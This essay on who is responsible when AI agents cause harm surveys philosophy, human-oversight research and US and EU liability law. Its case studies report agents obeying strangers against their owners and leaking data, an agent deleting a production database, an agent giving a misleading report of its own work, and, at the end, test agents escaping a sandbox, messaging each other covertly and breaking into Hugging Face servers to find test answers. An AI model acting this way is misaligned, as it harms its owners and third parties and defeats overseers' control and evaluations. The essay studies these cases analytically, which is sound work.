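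Other agents ran commands for almost anyone who asked. The agent from the password case also gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it. A researcher told two agents to reply to each other, and they kept going for at least nine days. One agent saved a link to rules that an outsider could edit, then shared the link with a second agent without being asked, so the outsider could influence both.

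The agents also resisted some attacks. They refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored messages, and one warned another about a suspicious request. The study shows that a stranger could get an agent to act against its owner through ordinary conversation, but it was designed to find failures, so it gives no failure rates. The agents had unusually broad permissions, and people prompted most of their actions.

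Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault for the lost email system: the researcher who requested the reset, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw, or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open. Outside an experiment, this would be a clear case of many hands. The person who requested the reset had been warned that it was drastic, and the owner and the developers could have limited what strangers could request. The case would be harder if the request came from a stranger using a false name, since that person might be plainly to blame but impossible to find.

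### What records can restore

Agent identity is meant to tie each action to a particular agent and to the person it acts for. At present, an agent's model receives instructions and other information as one stream of text, so it can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's imitation of them. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards that prioritises identity, authorisation and security. Identity is not enough without authorisation. PocketOS's agent used a genuine token, but the token allowed it to do too much.

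Logs can show what each party did if they record changes to the system itself. The agent's own report would have misled anyone investigating the supposedly deleted password. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls for records that also link each component to the people who built, deployed or maintained it. These links matter when add-ons that each passed a separate safety check cause harm together, because no single check would reveal the cause. The paper also calls for the records to be available while the agent is working, so that someone can intervene before the harm is irreversible.

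Hu and colleagues propose calculating responsibility from such records. They measure a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus what the probability would have been without that party's decisions. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to this contribution if the party should have foreseen the harm, and zero if the party could not have. Any remainder goes to institutions such as regulators and certifiers.

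In the table, removing any one reviewer's votes would leave at least one question without a majority and stop the change, so all three contributed equally. If all three had said yes to both questions, removing any one of them would change nothing, and the formula would give each a contribution of zero. The reviewers would escape responsibility by the excuse that Thompson rejected, and all the responsibility would pass to institutions. Hu and colleagues say that institutions bear this remainder when they had the power to close the gap but did not. The formula assigns institutions the remainder even if they did their job, in which case nothing justifies holding them responsible for it.

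The table is a perfect record of the vote, but it does not determine who is responsible for the change. If responsibility requires the power to guarantee a different result, no one is responsible if the reviewers voted at the same moment, and only C is responsible if they voted in the order A, B, C. All three are responsible by Braham and van Hees's test. More detailed logs would not help anyone choose between the tests or decide how much care the company owed its customers before it let three programs approve changes to its payments software.

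## Human approval as a way of keeping someone responsible

The company with the payments software could replace its three reviewing agents with an employee who approves or rejects each change. If a bad change then went live, customers would know whom to ask about it. Businesses and governments often add a person for this reason, either to approve an agent's steps in advance or to watch it work and step in. The employee is there to catch mistakes and to answer for any that get through. If the review doesn't catch mistakes, the company can still hold the employee responsible for failures they had little chance of preventing.

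### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires a system's behaviour to follow the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies both conditions to AI agents.

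A deployer can test for tracking by changing a reason and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. The housing association's agent would have left the bookings alone if the officer had not wanted duplicates cleared. But it would have merged the two boiler repairs whatever the tenant's age or the season, although the association had far more reason to be careful with an 81-year-old woman in winter. A distinction used by Baum and colleagues explains this mixed result. *Proximal* reasons are close to a single action, such as the wish to clear a duplicate, while *distal* reasons are the plans, values and commitments behind it, such as keeping tenants warm. A self-driving car can likewise brake and merge perfectly without responding to its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

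The reasons a system tracks must also be good ones. A landlord's agent might carry out the landlord's wish to neglect tenants who complain, but this would not count as meaningful control. Baum and colleagues therefore follow Veluwenkamp in requiring the system to track reasons that apply to the person in charge, whether or not that person cares about them.

Tracing requires the deployer to have someone who knows what the agent can reach and how it tends to fail. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could delete volumes, so nobody there understood what the agent could do. Having a person approve each step would not by itself meet either condition.

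Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would judge the approver only by how approval affects risk. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, they say there is a *control gap* when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. They think control gaps are the real problem because, in their view, there is no missing culprit to find. They later added that searching for one diverts attention from control gaps, and proposed a "duty of moral control" in response.

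The proposal is a useful corrective for a deployer who adds an approver mainly to have a name on the form, since an approver who catches nothing does not reduce the risk. It also implies that a deployer should remove the approver if software catches more mistakes, which many people would resist. The tenant's family would still want someone to explain the mistakes that the software missed.

### Why people approve without checking

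Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated recommendation over other evidence, including what one can see for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with volunteers doing a simulated flying task. Volunteers who had a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid monitored the instruments better.

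Even an approver who distrusts the machine may be unable to keep up with it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, who stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must take over when something goes wrong. An emergency calls for more skill than routine operation, but the operator gets less practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

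The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone asked to approve an agent's 200th step similarly needs to understand what the agent did in the first 199.

Watching continuously doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much either, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how the operator can know which of its decisions to reject, a job Bainbridge calls an "impossible task".

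Some of this applies less to AI agents than to chemical plants. A plant keeps running while the operator thinks, whereas an agent can wait for an answer. An agent can also describe in words what it is about to do. But an agent that waits for a careful answer at every step saves its user little time.

### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them.

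An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a program that judges each action before the agent takes it, blocked 89% of the same commands.

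The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers might take more care over their own databases. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. The fall from 17% to 5% fits what Bainbridge would predict, although people who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach fifty requests. Weaker evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. However, a model graded the sessions, and users who chose different settings may have been doing different work.

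Users were already starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission requests turned off. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its subscription plans. This is an improvement by Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's standard, but it leaves the user with the hardest decisions. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who by then is out of practice at answering. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

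People can also supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study of millions of interactions, found that newer users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (from when the agent starts working to when it stops) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to monitoring and stepping in when needed.

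That is plausible, but someone who approves each step has less need to interrupt, so the increase doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among businesses and developers building on Anthropic's models, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic relied on its own model to classify these actions and could not see any checks that customers made later. Interrupting the agent would have come too late for PocketOS.

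### Approving the plan instead of the steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they suggest that people do read plans. This fits the proposal by Baum and colleagues that the person in charge should do most of their work before the agent starts. That person would write down what the agent is for, what it may not do, which values should guide it when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must stop and ask. They would then inspect the results and revise the document.

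In one example, a research leader has an agent handle her correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason. But over a week, its refusals fall disproportionately on students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She could have approved every refusal and still been appalled by the pattern. Reviewing the refusals one at a time would not have revealed it, but an instruction to protect time for students might have prevented it.

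Baum and colleagues conclude that the research leader must answer for the instructions she set and for how well she inspected the results, whether or not she was at fault. Their conclusion applies Kiener's strict answerability to a person who never saw the harmful step. The proposal depends on agents reliably following such instructions. Baum and colleagues cite the failures that Shapira and colleagues recorded as a reason to doubt that agents will, and argue that people should postpone high-risk uses if agents can't.

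### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software registered an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but then delayed braking for a second because Uber had designed it to do so, to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software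 was driving.

Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking down at her phone, and police concluded that she was streaming a television show. The board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and lacking measures against their growing complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

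Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company, and no Uber engineer or executive faced charges. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Much of this fits Madeleine Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Vasquez had no say in the braking delay, the disabled emergency system or the loss of a second operator. The half-hour limit on attention suggests that Uber gave her a job nobody could do well for a whole shift.

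The case is an imperfect example, however, because Vasquez had some real control. She could have braked, and the board thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Looking at a phone is also different from losing concentration after hours of watching an empty road, so some blame was fair. It was unfair that only she was prosecuted, when the investigators had also found serious failings in the company that designed her job.

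### The school in Minab

In the Uber case, investigators published their findings and a court dealt with a named operator. Neither has happened after the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran.

The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that an Associated Press investigation found that at least one US missile hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the building was the intended target and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The US government rejected the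 mission's report and has not directly accepted responsibility. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior US officials have said the military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting program, to identify priority targets in the campaign. Reports of its part in choosing this target come from unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it for attack, and that some staff trusted the program's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. David Petraeus, a retired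 general, said he believed a human made the final decision, but that was his own assessment.

Other reports differ on where the failure occurred. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting platform displayed alerts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that public information and satellite images showed a school, but that reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

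These accounts may each be true of different people. If CNN's sources are right, some officials knew the information was stale and went ahead, so they have no excuse under the knowledge condition. A reviewer who saw only the old record might have a good one. Knowing that a human made the final decision is therefore not enough to assign blame. Blame also depends on what that person had seen, how long they had to look and whether they could have stopped the strike.

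None of the reports describes a machine that chose and attacked a target by itself, as in Sparrow's example. If they are accurate, many people might be to blame. The families lack something closer to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call public accountability. In October, Jason Crow, a member of Congress, wrote to the defence secretary asking for the inquiry's status and a public release date by the 26th. A month after that deadline, the findings were still secret. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that doesn't check cannot learn from its mistakes.

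### The duty of oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

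The Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context, so it doesn't demand a person's approval for every step. Baum and colleagues argue that for agents, the duty to watch for "unexpected performance" should cover patterns across many actions. If nobody can oversee an agent in this way, they say, whether the Act would forbid it should be decided case by case.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, it will not cover several of the cases discussed here. The Act excludes military uses, so it would not apply to a system like Maven. A coding agent or a repair calendar would probably not count as high-risk, though an agent that decides benefit claims for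 a city council probably would.

Telling overseers about automation bias may also achieve little. Anthropic's testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command.

### When it is fair to hold an approver responsible

Approvers need enough time to examine what they approve, enough information to reveal any problems, the competence to recognise them, and the power to refuse. These requirements follow from the control and knowledge conditions. An approver who lacks any of these four things through no fault of their own has at least a partial excuse.

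Missing information is easy to overlook because a request can look complete without it. Suppose Railway had asked someone at PocketOS to confirm the deletion but had shown only the volume's identification number. A person who believed the agent was working in the staging environment would probably have said yes. The housing officer would probably have approved the merger too, since the two jobs looked like one. Her approval would have been meaningful only if the request had shown that the bookings came from two tenants.

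Competence includes knowing when to doubt the machine. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says military analysts still need this ability. An approver can lose it by relying on the agent for the work itself. Power to refuse requires more than a "reject" button, because an employee may not feel free to use it if their manager complains whenever a refusal delays the work.

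Approvers can also fail to use the information and control they have. Vasquez could see the road and reach the brake, so the flaws in the software excuse her only partly. An official who dismissed a warning that intelligence was years out of date could not claim ignorance.

When one of the four is missing, the person to question is usually whoever could have supplied it. An employee who receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks or other work. A manager who sets up the job that way has accepted that some requests will be approved unread, and should answer for any dangerous one that is.

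## Who pays under existing law

An employee who approves a dangerous request may deserve some blame, but anyone injured as a result will usually sue the employer, which has more money. A court can order a defendant to pay even if the defendant did nothing wrong. If the tenant who spent a January weekend without heating lives in England, the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 makes her landlord, the housing association, responsible for keeping the heating in repair. Once the association knew that the boiler had broken, it had a reasonable time to mend it, and it could not defend itself merely by showing that it had chosen its booking software carefully. The court would have to decide whether a winter weekend was too long for a woman of 81 to wait, but it would not have to decide whether anyone deserved blame.

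PocketOS may have to bear most of the loss from the deletion of its database itself, even though several people could have prevented it. Suppose it sues in California.

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss of a kind that the law protects against. Reasonable care is the care a prudent person would have taken. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer's haystack caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. He said he had used his best judgement, but the court held that this wasn't enough. Someone can therefore be legally negligent and still have a fair moral excuse.

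The standard also changes over time. In an analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that precautions a court would accept now could seem careless once the industry has settled on firmer standards.

PocketOS's best negligence claim is probably against Railway. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, so Railway knew that people delete things by mistake and had an easy way to protect them. Railway would argue that PocketOS was also at fault because it left a powerful token where its agent could read it. California courts would then apply *comparative fault*, in which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. If PocketOS lost $100,000 and the jury put 40% of the fault on PocketOS, it could recover at most $60,000. Juries have to assign these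 percentages even though philosophers dispute whether responsibility can be divided this way.

The claim might fail before reaching a jury, because American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, particularly between businesses whose contract could have dealt with the risk. PocketOS got its data back, so its remaining losses are working time, goodwill and perhaps refunds. Someone with a physical injury would not face this obstacle.

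### Vicarious liability

Employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. The claimant has to prove that the employee committed a wrong, that the defendant employed them, and that the wrong was closely enough connected with the job. A rental firm could try to bring such a claim against PocketOS if an employee had been careless with the token, although the rule about financial losses would apply too.

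The doctrine probably does not cover the agent itself, because software owes no legal duties and so cannot commit a wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the deployer authorised the agent's conduct.

This can make it cheaper to use software than to employ people. If a clerk at the housing association had carelessly merged the two boiler repairs, the association would have had to pay for the clerk's negligence, even if it had done nothing wrong itself. When an agent merges them, no employee has been negligent. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks why a company would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI systems were cheaper and also freed it from liability for mistakes. He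 argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Courts would then need a standard for deciding when a program's action is wrongful, and the obvious one is how a competent person would have done the same job.

Agency law may also make a software supplier liable. A US court allowed discrimination claims against Workday, which makes hiring software, to proceed on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. According to PYMNTS, the supplier could therefore be directly liable as well as the employer. The court did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

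### Product liability

In most American states, commercial sellers are strictly liable for defective products. The claimant must prove that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused the harm. In design cases, courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available, which reintroduces much of negligence law.

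PocketOS could easily describe an alternative design in which Cursor's agent had to stop for approval before any command that deletes stored data. But American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. Product liability also mainly protects people and their other property, and leaves a business's lost income to contract law. Product liability claims are more promising for personal injuries, and Florida's attorney general has used a theory of this kind in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

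### Contract and terms of service

A claimant suing for breach of contract must prove that there was an agreement, that the other side broke it, and that the breach caused the loss. The claimant usually doesn't have to prove that the other side was careless. If PocketOS promised rental firms that its service would be available, an outage of more than 30 hours broke that promise, whichever company's software was at fault.

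PocketOS would then want to recover the money from its own suppliers. Standard terms for AI and cloud services typically offer the service "as is" and make customers responsible for checking its output and protecting their login details. They also exclude liability for lost profits and data, and cap any remaining liability at the customer's recent fees. On a plan costing $200 a month, a cap of twelve months' fees would be $2,400. PocketOS probably has no contract with Anthropic for this work, since it used the model through Cursor. Unless PocketOS's own terms protect it in the same way, it could owe money to its customers and recover almost nothing.

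California's Civil Code does not let such contract terms excuse fraud or deliberate injury, and Frankfurt Kurnit points out that terms agreed between businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators".

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which almost every US state has adopted, programs can also form contracts, even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. If a shopping agent orders forty chairs instead of four, its owner may therefore find it hard to argue that there was no contract. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases that customers didn't want. Amazon's case against Perplexity's shopping agent concerns whether the agent may enter customers' accounts, a matter of computer-crime law, so it won't settle who is responsible for unwanted purchases.

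### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Its message also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

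The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated this as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Relying on it caused a loss.

Courts allow this kind of claim for purely financial losses, so Moffatt could recover the overpaid part of the fare. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

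Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Schneier and others attribute the phrase "a separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but Rivers wrote it to summarize an argument that the airline hadn't explained. This makes the case weaker evidence that companies try to blame their software.

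Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he had no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may not have used AI. Rivers relied on the wrong answer itself and on the airline's failure to explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. A language model will sometimes give wrong answers however careful its deployer is, so applying the same reasoning to language models would come close to strict liability.

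Other courts need not follow the decision. The private-law scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told colleagues that the decision was low-level and analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but failed to produce them, and a better-prepared company might have won on that point.

### Google's AI summaries in German courts

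In January 2026, Google suggested the German word for "scam" to people searching for a Munich publisher's online shop. Those who included it in their search saw an AI-generated summary that began with "Yes". It described the business as known for dubious practices and linked it to companies it had no connection to. The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Google referred them to an online form and, three weeks later, asked for more information.

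On 28 May, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction ordering Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It did not award damages. German law allows an order to stop against anyone who causes an unlawful interference with another's rights, even without fault, so the publishers didn't need to prove carelessness.

The main issue was whether the summary was Google's own statement or that of its sources. As Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, under German law a search engine that only lists other people's pages is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that Google had made its own statement, because the summary rearranged its sources and added claims that none of them contained. The court found Google responsible "because it alone has influence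 over the AI's offering" (translated in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Google argued that users could check the summary by following the links. The court compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, for which the publisher can be liable even if readers could find the truth inside the paper.

The judges also reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have no adequate remedy, since the linked websites had never made the false claims. The judges thus treated a possible responsibility gap as a reason to hold someone liable. This is easier to justify for a court order than for blame, because a court can order a company to stop doing something whether or not the company deserves blame for it.

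Four days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims about AI search summaries. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court reasoned that users understand these texts as summaries of other people's websites. Both results could stand because the two courts applied different laws, but the courts disagreed about whether the summaries are Google's own words. Vetrugno's conclusion that German courts are converging on the Munich view, based on rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, is therefore premature. The Munich judgment was also not final, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

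### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing as a defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system that allegedly caused the harm, which includes deployers.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no case in which this defence had succeeded, and its *AB 316* (2025) gives only one example of an attempt, by Air Canada. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban on it "narrow but targeted". The ban creates no new liability, and the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground.

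Two business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended it in September 2025, and the final text lets defendants raise any other defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that other people or companies were at fault.

Suppose PocketOS overcame the rule about financial losses and sued Cursor. Cursor could not escape liability by arguing that the agent had deleted the volume on its own. But it could argue that the real cause was Railway deleting the volume without any delay, that no one could have expected a token for web domains to delete a database, and that PocketOS should have stored the token elsewhere. A jury could assign a percentage of the fault to Railway and PocketOS. It probably could not assign any to the agent, since the law refers only to the fault of a "person or entity".

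A defendant could therefore still use Matthias's claim that nobody can predict a learning machine as evidence about foreseeability. Its effect would depend on how precisely the harm had to be foreseeable, and courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was, which favours claimants. AB 316 also doesn't define "autonomously". If a company said that its agent acted in a way that no reasonable testing could have revealed, a judge would have to decide whether this was permitted evidence or the forbidden defence reworded.

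### The Federal Trade Commission

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, also rejected the idea that agents are independent actors. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that he objected to language that makes agents sound human because it may shield companies from liability. He said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Brinsa reports that he also claimed that when AI companies had said a system escaped human control, the records later showed it had done what it was told.

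The comparison with a tool doesn't fit PocketOS well, because nobody told the agent to delete the database. Ferguson could still say that people gave it the access it used. But his remarks are not law, and Brinsa shows that his record is more cautious than they suggest. In 2024, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a supplier is liable for customers' misuse of its product only if it knows or has reason to know that they will break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Ferguson did support a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. By that reasoning, Cursor would be more at risk for advertising guardrails, if the advertising was misleading, than for the deletion itself.

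Ferguson wants to use the FTC's existing powers. He told lawmakers in April that the agency should not become an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In late September, news outlets reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). Zweifel-Keegan adds that the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. Private companies cannot sue under the FTC Act, so PocketOS would still need its own claim under another law.

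### The European Union's new product rules

AB 316 only removes a defence, whereas the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes the claimant's case easier to prove. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces, although a substantial update can make one count as new. The 1985 directive left doubt about whether software was a product. The new one expressly includes software, and its preamble mentions AI systems, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

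The injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias, by contrast, argued that unpredictability removed the manufacturer's responsibility.

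If the tenant with hypothermia lived in an EU country, she could claim against the company that made the repair agent. She could also claim against the developer of the underlying model if the model was a defective component. The housing association would not be liable under the directive, because it only used the agent. Once she had presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence such as logs and test results, while protecting trade secrets. The court would have to presume a defect in any of these situations:

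- The manufacturer failed to disclose the evidence.
- The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

Even without any of these, the court would have to presume a defect or a causal link if the tenant showed that it was likely but technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer could try to rebut each presumption. It could also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law rules this defence out.

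The manufacturer would probably argue that the agent made fewer mistakes than the staff and was therefore as safe as anyone could expect. The tenant could answer that people are entitled to expect repair software to tell two flats apart. The directive does not settle whether a product that is on average safer than a person can be defective because of one failure. But it does prevent the manufacturer from excluding its liability to her by contract.

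Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for certain losses:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| The tenant's hypothermia | Yes, as a personal injury |
| The cost of recovering family photos that an agent deleted | Yes, because the family did not use the data for work |
| PocketOS's booking records | No, because PocketOS is a company and used the data for business |
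| Income that a self-employed courier loses when an agent cancels her jobs | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A job refused because a screening agent discriminated | No, because discrimination alone does not qualify |

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with some of the losses the product rules exclude, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have covered claims by companies as well as individuals, against deployers as well as developers, for any damage national law recognised. Claimants would still have had to show fault, so it would not have helped the tenant against a careful housing association.

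The proposed directive would mainly have helped claimants prove causation. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly refuses a shopkeeper a loan, and she loses a profitable order. She can prove that the bank ignored the supplier's instructions for monitoring the agent, but not that proper monitoring would have changed the decision. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's credit. The court could also have presumed that the bank's fault led to the refusal, if that was reasonably likely, and left the bank to disprove it. Whether she could claim for a purely financial loss would still have depended on national law. Without the directive, she must also rely on national law to obtain the evidence and prove the link.

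## Harms existing law may leave uncovered, and proposed remedies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test measured how well the agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had omitted some of the safeguards that its public products have because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

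The agents got out of the sandbox and onto the internet. They found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and over several days they ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. Most of the agents already had the right answer, so the break-in did not improve their scores, but they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical".

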